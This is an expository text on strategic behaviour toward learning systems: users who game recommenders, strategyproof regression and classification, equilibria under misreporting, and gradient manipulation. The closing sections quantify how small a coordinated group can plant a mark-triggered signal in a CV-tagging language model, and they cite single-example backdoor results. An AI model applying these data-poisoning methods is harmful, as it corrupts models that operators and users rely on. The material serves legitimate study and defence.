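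The proof relies on a peculiar user, who gains when the operator does either very well or very badly. A tiny change in the algorithm can switch this user from one extreme to the other. The theorem therefore shows that there is no guarantee when data come from strategic users, but it gives little indication of how large the error would be for ordinary viewers.

### Algorithms that leave no reason to strategize

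If strategizing spoils data for later use, an operator might try to remove users' reason to do it. Cen and colleagues call an algorithm, together with its list of user models, $\kappa$-*trustworthy* if a user can't do better in the long run than by behaving naively, and if naive behaviour gives them an average payoff of at least $\kappa$. Without the second condition, a service that recommended only videos everyone hates would qualify, because strategizing couldn't improve anyone's recommendations.

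They suggest two ways to get closer to this. An operator can offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds, so that people can switch feeds when their mood changes instead of hiding half of their tastes. It can also provide easy ways to complain about recommendations, which would show where its models of users are wrong.

The definition's main weakness is that it ignores what users believe about how an algorithm works, even though they act on those beliefs. In the music-player experiment, a sentence or two about the algorithm changed people's behaviour. An operator could meet both conditions and still receive strategic data from users who don't believe it has met them. Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out perception, which makes the definition precise but removes much of what people ordinarily mean by trust.

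It is also hard to check whether an algorithm is trustworthy, because that depends on the user's payoffs, which the operator does not know. The same algorithm can be trustworthy for one user and not for another. Feedback tools don't fully solve this problem, because complaints are also data that users can supply strategically, as they do likes. Some operators may not want to solve it. Cen and colleagues accept that an operator may prefer strategic users if it gains enough from them and has little other use for its data.

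### Exaggerating one's difference from others

The film example has one user and a fixed list of models. Real services also use their users' behaviour to learn what kinds of people there are, so one person's signals affect how the service interprets other users' behaviour. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that this can do harm even when the user and the operator want exactly the same thing.

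In the model, a new user first sees some of each type of content while the operator learns their tastes. The operator then recommends one type, assuming that the user watched what they liked. Users belong to either a majority or a minority, and content is either mainstream or aimed at one of the two groups. Majority users like all of the content aimed at them, most mainstream content and none of the minority's. Minority users like most mainstream content and most of the content aimed at them, say 90 per cent of each, but none of the majority's.

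If a minority user watches mainstream videos in the trial period and, by chance, none from their own group, the operator will take them for a majority user and recommend content they don't like at all. When later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial period, the user's best plan is to skip mainstream videos altogether, even though they would enjoy nine out of ten of them. The example needs a fairly large minority, a little over 40 per cent of users, because with a smaller one the operator would guess that someone who watched nothing belongs to the majority.

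Haupt and colleagues add that minority users will watch everything aimed at their group, including videos they dislike. This doesn't follow from the example's assumptions, because a person who watches only minority content will get it anyway. But it matches what some people told them in a survey about TikTok. One respondent was careful to finish videos in the "correct" category, even uninteresting ones, and to skip videos in the "wrong" categories.

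Exaggeration can also hurt the rest of the group. If most members act more stereotypically than they naturally would, the operator will come to see the whole group that way and be more likely to misjudge a member who behaves naturally. Although nobody has a reason to stop alone, Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each person would do at least as well if the others in their group stopped exaggerating.

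They propose three changes. The operator could assume that the minority is larger than it appears in the data, choose the trial-period videos more carefully, or promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos. If minority users believed that promise, they could watch mainstream videos without risk and would have no reason to skip them.

### Evidence from real platforms

Surveys suggest that many people have tried to influence their own recommendations. In the TikTok survey by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60 per cent of respondents said they did so. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 100 American users of recommendation platforms, of whom 68 had interacted with content to change their own recommendations and 62 had avoided content for the same reason. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier work on TikTok users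 who changed whom they followed and what they shared so that their feeds would fit their identities.

All of this evidence is self-reported, mostly by people who take online surveys. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, someone who once liked a song to get more of the same counts as much as someone who plans every click. The surveys therefore don't rule out the view in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that strategic behaviour by users is probably quite limited, since most people lack the knowledge or patience for it. Many people may strategize now and then, but their strategic actions may still be a small share of the data.

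*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform reminded users to go to sleep. The reminders raised late-night engagement by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the recommender, which learned from what users did during the campaign and then reinforced it. The users were not trying to teach the recommender anything, so the result is evidence that changed behaviour can retrain a recommender, but not that people do this on purpose.

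## When a contributor gains by misreporting, and learners that remove the gain

A viewer who skips a cat video is training a model of their own tastes. When several people share one model, each may want it to fit their own view, and one person's false report can pull it away from everyone else's.

### The mean and the median

The simplest shared model is a single number. Suppose five people want it to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each is happier the closer it is to their own figure. The operator asks everyone for their preferred number and takes the mean. If everyone answers honestly, the mean is 4. But the person who wants 6 can get it by reporting 16, which raises the total to 30 and the mean to 6.

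If the operator takes the median instead, honest answers again give 4, but reporting 16 in place of 6 leaves it at 4, because two reports still lie below 4 and two above it. This person can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which moves it further from 6.

The difference comes from the loss that each rule minimises. The mean is the number $m$ that minimises the sum of squared differences $(m-y_i)^2$. Each term has slope $2(m-y_i)$, so a report pulls harder on the model the further away it is, and anyone can pull harder by exaggerating. The median minimises the sum of absolute differences $|m-y_i|$. Here every report pulls with the same strength at any distance, so a report of 16 counts for as much as a report of 6. The pulls balance when as many reports lie above the model as below it.

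The fifth person still has some influence. If the others report 2, 3, 4 and 5, the fifth can set the median anywhere from 3 to 4 by reporting a number in that range. Someone who wants 6 can truthfully report 6 and get 4, the closest possible result.

### When each person cares about one prediction

Dekel and colleagues showed that the advantage of absolute loss carries over to regression, where a model predicts a number from features. In their simplest setting, each contributor holds one example. The operator knows the example's features, but only the contributor knows its true label, and the contributor wants the model's prediction to be close to that label. An internet provider might be in this position if a model decides how much traffic to send it, since too little traffic loses it revenue and too much overloads it.

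They proved that a learner that minimises absolute loss is then strategyproof. It is even *group strategyproof*, meaning that if a group lies together and one member gains, another must lose. The proof requires a fixed rule for breaking ties and a *convex* family of functions, which is one that contains every blend of any two of its functions. Straight lines form such a family.

Squared loss has no such guarantee, and neither does any other convex loss whose slope grows without limit as the error grows. Unless the family can fit every possible set of labels exactly, a contributor can gain by lying for some sets of labels. Losses that grow more slowly than distance can fail too, because a contributor can gain by moving their report towards the others. Suppose four people want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the operator minimises the sum of the square roots of the distances. The result is 2. If the person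 who wants 6 reports 4, the result rises to 4, which is closer to what they want. This happens because the loss favours matching some reports exactly, and two of the reports are now 4.

### When one person supplies many labels

Absolute loss is not enough to remove the gain from misreporting when a contributor cares about several predictions. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the model must predict the same number for all six cases. One contributor labels three of them 1, 1 and 0, and another labels the other three 0, 0 and 1. The labels are evenly split, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which is wrong on the first contributor's first two cases. If that contributor instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the model predicts 1, which is wrong only on their third case.

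Payments can remove this gain. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each contributor pays the loss that the model causes the others, as measured by the others' reports. Suppose every wrong label costs 1. If the first contributor is honest, they bear 2 for their own errors and pay 1 for the other's, for a total of 3. If they lie, they bear 1 and pay 2, which is also 3. In general, each contributor's total cost is now the loss that the learner is already trying to minimise, so lying can't help them. The operator can also hand money back, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what the recipient reported.

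The scheme works for any loss function, but it assumes that people value errors in money at a known rate. It also requires an operator that can collect payments from contributors, which Dekel and colleagues consider impractical in many internet settings. Members of a group can still cheat the scheme by lying in ways that lower one another's payments.

Their alternative without payments, *project-and-fit*, first finds the model that best fits each contributor's own labels and replaces those labels with the model's predictions. It then fits one model to all the replacement labels. In the example, the first step already turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, so the contributor gains nothing by exaggerating the labels that way.

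Project-and-fit gives up some accuracy to remove the gain from misreporting. Suppose one contributor has 51 labels of 0 and 50 of 1, and another has 101 labels of 1. The best single answer is 1, with 51 errors. Project-and-fit changes all the first contributor's labels to 0, which creates a tie, and it breaks the tie by choosing 0, with 151 errors. Dekel and colleagues proved that project-and-fit's total absolute loss is never more than three times the minimum when the model is one number, or a line through the origin with one feature. They also proved that no strategyproof learner without payments can guarantee less than three times the minimum in these cases.

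Project-and-fit is no longer strategyproof when lines need not pass through the origin. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that once a linear model has two or more features and each person supplies at least three labels, the only strategyproof learners that can fit any consistent data are dictatorships. A dictatorship fits the model to one fixed person's data, ignores everyone else's, and can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best model.

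### Straight lines in many dimensions

Chen and colleagues returned to the case where each contributor holds one example and asked which other learners are strategyproof. They first showed that minimizing absolute loss remains group strategyproof if the operator gives some examples more weight or adds a convex penalty for complicated models, as engineers often do.

They also found a family of learners that do not minimise a loss. With one feature, the operator uses it to split the examples into a left group and a right group, then draws the line that passes through the median example of each group, meaning that half the group's other examples lie on or above the line and half on or below it. With $d$ features, the learner needs $d+1$ groups and fits a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a line in more dimensions.

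Comparing the line from honest reports with the line after some people lie shows why lying doesn't help. Two different lines cross at most once, so over at least one of the two groups one line is entirely above the other. If, say, the new line is higher over the left group, it can pass through the median there only if someone whose true value was on or below the old line reported a value on or above the new one. That person's prediction has moved further from their true value, so they have lost by lying. The operator must choose the groups using only features that contributors can't change, and must choose them so that the argument still works in more dimensions.

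Perote and Perote-Peña had earlier proposed a broader family of median-based lines and published a proof that these lines were strategyproof. Chen and colleagues found an error in the proof and examples in which a contributor gains by lying.

A learner can be strategyproof without being useful. Chen and colleagues give the example of one that returns the same flat line whatever people report. They therefore compared strategyproof learners with *ordinary least squares*, which minimises squared loss on honest data, and proved that every strategyproof learner has, in the worst case, at least twice the squared loss of ordinary least squares.

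The proof uses the fact that a strategyproof learner always treats a contributor as the median treated the fifth person above. The other reports fix a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $h$ for the contributor's prediction, which is

$$\hat y=\operatorname{median}(y,\ell,h)$$

when the contributor reports $y$. Now let everyone report 0 except one person, whose features are far from the rest and who reports $Y$. Chen and colleagues place this person at a distance where the best line has a squared loss of $Y^2/2$, while the best line that passes exactly through their point has a loss of $Y^2$. If $h$ is above zero, set $Y=h$. The learner must then pass through the point, for twice the minimum loss. If $h$ is zero or less, set $Y=1$. The learner misses by at least 1, so its loss is at least 1 when the minimum is 1/2.

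Minimising absolute loss can lead to a much larger squared loss than this, of the order of $n$ times the minimum with $n$ contributors. Chen and colleagues left open whether some strategyproof learner has a better guarantee. These are worst cases, though, and an operator worried about a few extreme reports might prefer absolute loss even if everyone were honest.

### Classifiers and random dictators

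A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as spam and not spam. If each person labels one case, choosing between two labels, and cares only about how that case is classified, minimising the number of errors is strategyproof, because flipping the label can only push the model away from the classification that person wants. The difficulty again comes from people who supply many labels.

Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, give the example of a committee deciding whether to continue a strike of teaching assistants at the Hebrew University. Each member reports how many assistants in their department support the strike, and the committee decides by the total. If 60 per cent of the economics department is opposed, its representative serves that majority by reporting that everyone is opposed. For a choice between two options like this, Meir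 and colleagues found a strategyproof rule that makes at most three times the minimum number of errors, and a randomised one that makes at most twice the minimum on average. They proved that neither figure can be improved.

When there are more possible classifiers, they assume that everyone labels the same cases. In their example, a company trains a spam filter by asking managers to label the last 1,000 emails sent to all employees. The head of research thinks that about 90 per cent of the sales department's messages are unimportant, but marks all of them as spam. The head of sales expects this and marks none of them as spam.

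The company can remove both motives by choosing one manager at random and fitting the filter to that manager's labels alone. A manager whom the company picks is best off having told the truth, and the labels of the others make no difference. This *random dictator* sounds wasteful, but its average error has a limit. Let $c^*$ be the filter with the fewest errors in total, and let $d_i$ be the number of emails on which it disagrees with manager $i$. If the company picks manager $i$, it uses the filter $c_i$ that fits $i$ best, which disagrees with $i$ on at most $d_i$ emails. Its disagreements with another manager $j$ are then at most

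$$d(c_i,j)\le d(c_i,i)+d(i,c^*)+d(c^*,j)\le 2d_i+d_j.$$

Averaged over all choices of dictator, the total is at most $3-2/n$ times the minimum for $n$ managers, or 2.8 times for ten. If each manager's labels fit some available filter perfectly, the bound falls to $2-2/n$.

No strategyproof learner can guarantee a factor below $3-2/n$ in general. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* shows that this is because, under the assumption of shared cases, every strategyproof learner must in effect pick a dictator at random. Meir and colleagues also showed that a learner that doesn't use randomness can do far worse, with a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of contributors. So an operator that insists on honest labels from managers has to accept a filter that reflects only one manager's opinion.

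### What happens when everyone lies

Most learners used in practice are not strategyproof. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, studied what such a learner produces when contributors know how it works and respond to one another. They considered learners that minimise the sum of errors, each raised to some power $p$ above 1, with or without a convex penalty, which includes ordinary least squares ($p=2$). Reports must fall within a fixed range, because otherwise people on opposite sides could exaggerate against each other for ever.

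Suppose the five people from the first example must submit reports between 0 and 20, and the operator takes the mean. Their reports settle when the people who want 2, 3 and 4 report 0, the person who wants 5 reports 5, and the person who wants 6 reports 20. The mean is then 5. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report, because each person either has the mean they want or has already gone to the end of the range. The sum of squared errors, measured against what people actually want, is 15, up from 10 when everyone reports honestly.

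Hossain and Shah proved that an equilibrium always exists for their class of learners. There may be several equilibria, but they all lead to the same model. They also proved that some strategyproof learner would return this model from honest reports. In the example, that learner takes the median of the five true wishes together with the fixed numbers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This median is also 5.

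An operator that replaced the mean with this strategyproof rule would therefore get honest data but not a better model, at least if its contributors had been playing the equilibrium. To improve the model, it would have to choose a different strategyproof rule, such as the plain median, which gives 4.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. Suppose 99 people want 0, one wants 1, and reports must lie between 0 and 100. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 0.01 and the total squared error is 0.99. If the person who wants 1 reports 100 instead, the mean becomes 1 and the error rises to 99, a hundred times as much. Hossain and Shah showed that when the model is a single number and there is no penalty term, the worst-case ratio between these two errors grows in proportion to the number of contributors, even if only one of them is strategic. In the example, the median would have given 0, with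 a total squared error of 1.

For lines, the ratio of the squared error to the minimum has no upper limit. In one example, two of four contributors have features that differ by only $\varepsilon$, so small changes in their predictions tilt the line a lot, and the squared error is at least $1+1/\varepsilon^2$ times the minimum. With a gap of 0.1, it is at least 101 times the minimum. A penalty term does not prevent this if the operator gives it enough weight.

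Average results were much milder. In experiments with real and synthetic data, the ratio fell quickly as the number of contributors grew. It rose with the number of features, until the model had enough of them to fit every contributor exactly. It also rose with the power $p$, and minimising absolute loss did no worse than the equilibrium under any higher power. Hossain and Shah had expected a trade-off because they measured accuracy by squared error, which ordinary least squares minimises on the reports it gets.

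The analysis assumes that contributors can find the equilibrium, which requires them to know a good deal about one another. If they instead take turns adjusting their reports, they may not reach it in a finite number of steps under ordinary least squares, though in the experiments they usually reached it quickly.

### Payments during training

Larger models learn in many small steps, which gives participants more chances to interfere. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies organisations that train a model together without a central server. Each keeps its data private, computes a *gradient* (the adjustment that would reduce its own loss) and exchanges updated models with its neighbours. Unlike people who only supply data, these participants can change the gradients directly.

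A participant can cheat by multiplying every gradient they send by a factor $a$ greater than 1. Chen and Wang calculate that when $N$ participants estimate an average, this shrinks the distance between the result and the cheater's preferred answer to $N/(a+N-1)$ of what it was. If the five people above trained their number this way and the one who wants 6 used $a=6$, the result would move from 4 to 5. That person's squared error would fall from 4 to 1, while the average squared error over all five would rise from 2 to 3.

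Earlier remedies have drawbacks in this setting. VCG payments normally need a central server, and the money participants pay in may not equal the money paid out. Adding random noise to the training limits the effect of any one participant's lie, but it also makes the final model less accurate.

Chen and Wang instead have neighbours pay each other. After each step, two neighbours compare how abruptly their models have changed course, and the one with the larger change pays the other in proportion to the difference between the squared sizes of the two changes. Inflated gradients tend to cause larger changes, so they cost the neighbour who reports them money. Since every payment goes to a neighbour, the scheme needs no outside funds.

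They proved that if the other participants are honest, the total a cheat can gain stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, and the model still converges to the correct solution. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because it depends on the others' honesty. The proof covers convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have. The payments depend on the size of a change and not on its cause, so an honest participant with unusual data could have to pay in the early rounds, but expected payments between honest participants fall to zero as training goes on.

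### When the operator discounts what it hears

An operator that can neither pay people nor use a strategyproof learner can still allow for their bias. In the game that Aryal and colleagues study, a user who always wants a higher number than the data support can influence the operator only if the gap $b$ is below 1/4. Their solution also shows how much information survives. The user's reports divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the operator learns only which interval the true number is in. The greatest possible number of intervals is the largest $n$ for which

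$$2b\,n(n-1)<1.$$

With $b=0.1$, there are two intervals. With $b=0.01$, there are seven, and they widen towards the top, from about 0.02 of the range for the lowest to about 0.26 for the highest. High claims are less informative because the operator knows that the user would like to claim more.

This vagueness also hurts the user. If the user could prove the true number, the operator would adopt it and the user's squared loss would be $b^2$, or 0.01 when $b=0.1$. With two intervals, the expected loss is about 0.04. The user would therefore benefit from a way to make honesty credible, such as an audit.

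A user may be able to report more honestly when the model has many parameters. The user may want to shift the parameters in only one direction, such as towards more generous loan scores, and agree with the operator about everything else. Aryal and colleagues show that if the disputed part is statistically independent of the rest, the user can report the rest exactly and be vague only about the disputed part. Without such structure, finding the user's best report is computationally intractable in general.

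They tested their method on four datasets, including loan and school admission records, with a linear classifier and a small neural network. They compared it with an outcome in which the operator ignored the user's report. The method did better in 50 to 100 per cent of trials when they varied the bias, depending on the dataset and the model, and in 0 to 88 per cent when they varied the noise in training. Ignoring the report is a weak baseline, since even a vague report should be more useful than none.

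### Assumptions that fail in large models

All these results depend on knowing something about what people want. If people can rank three or more outcomes in any order, a classic theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that the only strategyproof way to choose among all of them is to obey one fixed person. The median escapes this because each person has one favourite number and likes others less the further away they are. Aryal and colleagues assume still more, namely that the operator knows the size of the user's bias. An operator that trains a language model on ratings from thousands of people can't know whether each one wants shorter answers, kinder ones or more favourable mentions of an employer. (Preference feedback also faces an impossibility result of its own.)

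The guarantees for absolute loss also assume one label per person. Raters usually judge many answers, so they can give up some labels to win others, as in the example with six cases. Project-and-fit prevents this only for very simple models.

Models with many parameters cause other problems. The learner that uses $d+1$ groups needs more contributors than features, and Chen and colleagues do not know whether suitable groups of a reasonable size always exist, even with two features. The theorem on absolute loss allows any number of features, but it requires a convex family of functions and a learner that finds the best-fitting one. Neural networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form a convex family, and training them may not find the best fit.

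A larger model can also remove a reason to lie, because a model flexible enough to reproduce every label gives honest contributors exactly the predictions they want for their own examples. This works only for contributors who care about nothing beyond those examples. People who write or rate text for a language model usually care about its answers to other people's questions, and a false label may still change those answers.

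Finally, the theorems assume a fixed list of contributors, but on the internet one person can open many accounts. In the first example, the person who wants 6 can't move the median by exaggerating, but can move it to 5 by adding two accounts that also report 6, or to 6 by adding four. Group strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that some member of a lying group will lose, and that member can be a fake account with no interests of its own. A random dictator is just as vulnerable. If one of ten managers adds 90 fake accounts to the draw, that manager's labels will decide the filter 91 per cent of the time.

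## How small a coordinated group can be

Fake accounts help one person move a median by increasing their share of the data. Real people can do the same by agreeing on what to submit, though they need more than half of the reports to control the median completely. A far smaller share can be enough to change how a model classifies CVs or videos, because a group can concentrate on inputs that hardly anyone else supplies. Hardt and colleagues worked out how small the group can be and tested the result on the freelancers' CVs.

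### A mixture of two distributions

In their model, each contributor has one example, drawn from the base distribution $\mathcal{P}_0$. A share $\alpha$ of the contributors form a collective and change their examples by an agreed rule. If $\mathcal{P}^*$ is the distribution of the changed examples, the operator receives the mixture

$$\mathcal{P}=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}^*+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0,$$

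and the learner fits a model $f$ to it. The collective's success, $S(\alpha)$, is the probability that the model does what the collective wants on a randomly chosen case. The *critical mass* for a target $S^*$ is the smallest $\alpha$ for which some rule gives $S(\alpha)\ge S^*$.

For one freelancer among 25,000, $\alpha$ is only 0.00004, normally too little to change what the model learns from the rest of the mixture. Hardt and colleagues add that this holds only under reasonable limits on how people can change their data. Without such limits, one person may be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single extreme example can plant a signal in a linear model or a simple neural network. They did not study whether an operator's filters would catch it, and a freelancer cannot easily make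 an example extreme if it has to look like a CV.

### Planting a signal

To plant a signal, the collective picks a mark and a target label $y^*$. Let $g(x)$ be the input $x$ with the mark added. Each member who would have submitted $(x,y)$ submits $(g(x),y^*)$ instead. The collective succeeds to the extent that the finished model gives the target label to anyone's input once it carries the mark:

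$$S(\alpha)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{P}_0}\{f(g(x))=y^*\}.$$

Suppose first that the learner is ideal, meaning that for every possible input it picks the label that occurs most often with that input. Then unmarked examples don't affect how it labels marked ones, so the collective only has to outnumber the outsiders whose inputs already happen to carry the mark.

Suppose 1,000 members submit marked inputs and label them with the target label, while 100 outsiders submit marked inputs with other labels. The outsiders can keep the target label from winning at an input only if they submit at least as many examples of it as the members do. Their 100 examples can match at most 100 of the members' examples, so the target label wins at inputs that account for at least 900 of the members' 1,000. Since the members are a random sample of the population, the model gives the target label to at least 90 per cent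 of all marked inputs.

Two quantities from this calculation appear in the general result. The mark's *rarity*, $\xi$, is the share of the base distribution that already carries it, so a smaller $\xi$ means a rarer mark. The *gap*, $\Delta$, is the most by which another label's share exceeds the target label's share at any marked input in the base distribution. It is 1 if all the outsiders at some marked input use the same rival label. If 60 per cent of the outsiders at each marked input use one rival label and 40 per cent use the target, the gap is 0.2, and 100 outsiders obstruct the collective as much as 20 would if they all used the rival label.

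Real learners are not ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also allow for an error $\varepsilon$. A learner with error $\varepsilon$ picks the best label for probabilities that may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each marked input. They prove that

$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\xi .$$

With an ideal learner ($\varepsilon=0$) and the worst possible gap ($\Delta=1$), the critical mass is at most

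$$\alpha^*\le\frac{\xi}{1-S^*+\xi}.$$

For a 90 per cent target and $\xi=0.001$, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent of the data. For $\xi=0.0001$ it is about 0.1 per cent. Among 25,000 CVs, $\xi=0.001$ means that about 25 outsiders use the mark, so the collective needs about 250 members, or ten per outsider. A 99 per cent target would require about a hundred per outsider. These ratios are enough even in the worst case, in which the outsiders' marked CVs all fall where they obstruct the collective most. If those CVs were spread over the possible inputs in the same way as the members', slightly more than one member per outsider would be enough.

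The bound stays small even when the learner is moderately bad. With $\Delta=1$ and $\xi=0.001$, an error of 0.1 raises it from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and an error of 0.4 raises it to nearly 5 per cent. At an error of 0.5, which covers every possible classifier, the guarantee disappears.

The mark can also be a trait that people already have. Hardt and colleagues mention a collective that tries to help a vulnerable group by submitting examples that resemble the group's and giving them the favourable label. The group's members then don't have to add anything to their own data, but $\xi$ becomes the group's share of the population. If the group is 0.1 per cent of the population, the collective still needs at most 1 per cent of the data, but if the group is 5 per cent, that bound rises to a third.

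### When members can change only their features

If members can't change their labels, a collective can use only the members who already have the target label. They add the mark to their CVs, and the other members leave theirs unchanged.

This works only if people with the target label turn up among all kinds of CVs. If nobody with a certain kind of CV is a database administrator, no member can submit a marked CV of that kind with that label. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that, whatever the input, the target label has at least some probability $p$ in the base distribution. With an ideal learner, the result is

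$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-p}{p\,\alpha}\,\xi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha^*\le\frac{(1-p)\,\xi}{(1-S^*)\,p}.$$

For $\xi=0.001$, $p=0.1$ and a 90 per cent target, the bound is 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when members can change labels. Most of the difference arises because members without the target label can't help. If a tenth of members have that label, a collective with 9 per cent of the data can mark only 0.9 per cent of the data, about the same share as when members can change labels.

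The sizes below are enough for 90 per cent success against an ideal learner.

| Share of base distribution with the mark | Features and labels | Features only, $p=0.1$ | Features only, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 90% | no guarantee |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |

Because $p$ is a minimum over all inputs, a few unusual CVs could make it tiny and the guarantee useless. Hardt and colleagues suggest excluding such cases. If $p$ is much larger on 99 per cent of the population, the collective can apply the theorem to that 99 per cent and accept a small loss for the rest.

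### Erasing a signal

A collective may instead want a model to ignore some information, such as a video's length or a sensitive demographic feature. Here $g(x)$ is the input $x$ with that information removed, for example by setting the feature to one fixed value. The collective succeeds when the model gives $x$ and $g(x)$ the same label.

Members leave their features alone and submit whichever label is likeliest for $g(x)$. As an invented example, take a service that rates videos as good or poor and creators who want it to treat every video as if it lasted ten minutes. Suppose that 55 per cent of the ten-minute videos on some subject are good, but only 45 per cent of the hour-long ones. Left to itself, an ideal learner rates the hour-long videos poor. Members who have made hour-long videos submit them with the label "good", and the rating changes once

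$$\alpha+0.45(1-\alpha)>0.55(1-\alpha),$$

which requires $\alpha$ to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The size that the collective needs depends on how much the labels really vary with the information it wants to erase. For each input, take the label whose probability changes most when $x$ becomes $g(x)$, and call the average of these changes $\tau$. Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau-\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha}.$$

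With an ideal learner, $\tau=0.05$ and a 90 per cent target, the critical mass is at most $0.1/(0.1+0.1)$, or 50 per cent. Lowering that bound to 9 per cent would require $\tau=0.005$, which means the feature hardly mattered to begin with.

Erasing a signal takes so many more people than planting one because the collective can't choose which inputs to influence. To plant a signal, members' data only has to outweigh other data on marked inputs, where there may be almost none. To erase one, it has to outweigh everyone else's on ordinary inputs, and a collective that makes up 1 per cent of the population supplies only about 1 per cent of the data on each kind of video.

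*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a simulation. A platform collects descriptions of cars and grades them Excellent, Good, Average or Poor, while a collective campaigns against a certain kind of SUV. The mark fixes every feature of the car except the country of manufacture, so only five of the about 2.4 billion possible cars carry it. Members who plant a signal can put all their examples on those five cars, while members who erase one have to leave theirs scattered over the 2.4 billion.

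The learner's errors also matter more when a collective erases a signal than when it plants one. The bound for planting multiplies the effect of $\varepsilon$ by $\xi$, which is small, but the bound for erasing doesn't reduce it. With an error of 0.1, the theorem for erasing can't guarantee 90 per cent success even if every contributor joins. To erase a signal, members also need to know the most likely label for $g(x)$, which they would have to estimate from their pooled data, whereas to plant one they need to know only the mark and the target.

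### The experiment on freelancers' CVs

Hardt and colleagues tested both ways of planting a signal, but not erasing one, on the language model that tags freelancers' CVs with skills. They varied the collective's size and methods across more than 2,000 training runs. They targeted three skills: database administrator (on 11 per cent of the CVs), web developer (23 per cent) and software developer (50 per cent).

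The mark was a formatting symbol, a small dash that no other CV used. Members inserted it after every 20 words. Once the model was trained, the researchers added the mark to every test CV. They counted how often the model predicted the target skill and how often that skill was its top prediction.

When members could change both text and labels, the collective consistently controlled the model with well under 0.5 per cent of the data, or fewer than 125 CVs, for all three skills and on both measures. A few dozen extra people could therefore make the model give a meaningless mark more weight than the rest of the CV.

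Collectives that changed only text needed about 10 per cent of the CVs that already had the target skill. This is about 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset for the three skills, or very roughly 250 to 1,250 CVs. The theorem also counts members without the skill, who do nothing, so by its count the collective is about 10 per cent of all freelancers in each case. At that size, the collective could reliably get the target skill included among the model's predictions, but could not reliably make it the top one.

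The likely reason is that $p$ was too small. If a CV strongly suggests that its owner is a web developer, a mark that points to database administration may add a tag without displacing the top one. To test this, Hardt and colleagues gave random labels to up to 30 per cent of the training data, chosen at random, so that every kind of CV had some chance of carrying the target label. Even a small proportion of random labels made the text-only collective much better at controlling the top prediction.

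This result is awkward for operators because it implies that careless labelling weakens the honest evidence that a planted mark has to outweigh. Hardt and colleagues generalise from it, suggesting that collectives are especially powerful wherever the data contain many weak signals, as data with many features tend to. But random labels are a rather artificial way to weaken the evidence, so the experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the generalisation.

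The model made between one and five passes through the data, and both of the collective's methods worked better with more passes, as one would expect if training lowers $\varepsilon$. Whether the mark appeared every 10 words or every 50 made little difference. That also fits the theory, because success depends on how many other CVs contain the symbol at all.

### Marks that coincide and members who make mistakes

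Later experiments on the same CVs show that success depends heavily on the mark being rare to the model and on all members using the same one. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, again found success rates near 100 per cent for a collective that acted alone and changed labels as well as text. When two collectives acted at once, they sometimes interfered with each other even with different symbols and different targets. In one such case, neither symbol occurred in any other CV, but the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two as identical. A symbol that nobody else has used can therefore still be the same, to the model, as one that other people are using.

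Hardt and colleagues assume that every member follows instructions. *Sync or Sink* examines what happens when some members make mistakes, such as using a different symbol or putting the right one in the wrong places. A collective with 0.5 per cent of the data succeeded almost completely when nobody made mistakes. When members made mistakes in both the symbol and the label, its success fell below 60 per cent at the highest error rates, which went up to half of the membership. Mistakes in the symbol alone did much less damage to a collective of that size, and using the wrong symbol was worse than misplacing the right one.

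A collective with 0.25 per cent of the data and 10 per cent errors did better than one twice as large with 40 per cent errors. With 20,000 CVs in training, about 45 members of the smaller collective followed the instructions correctly, compared with about 60 in the larger one. Since the larger collective still did worse, members who make mistakes must do some harm beyond failing to help. If they attach random labels to a mark that resembles the agreed one, they are in effect working against the collective. An organiser may do better to explain the instructions again than to recruit more people.

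### Sufficient and necessary sizes

The theorems give sizes that are enough under their assumptions, but a smaller collective may also succeed. Gauthier and colleagues compared such guarantees with results from their car simulation. With a million cars, they calculated that a collective with about 10 per cent of the data would be enough to have the marked SUVs graded Poor. In the simulation, just under 5 per cent was enough. For the more modest aim of keeping the grade from being Excellent, the calculated size was again about 10 per cent, but about 3 per cent was enough in the simulation.

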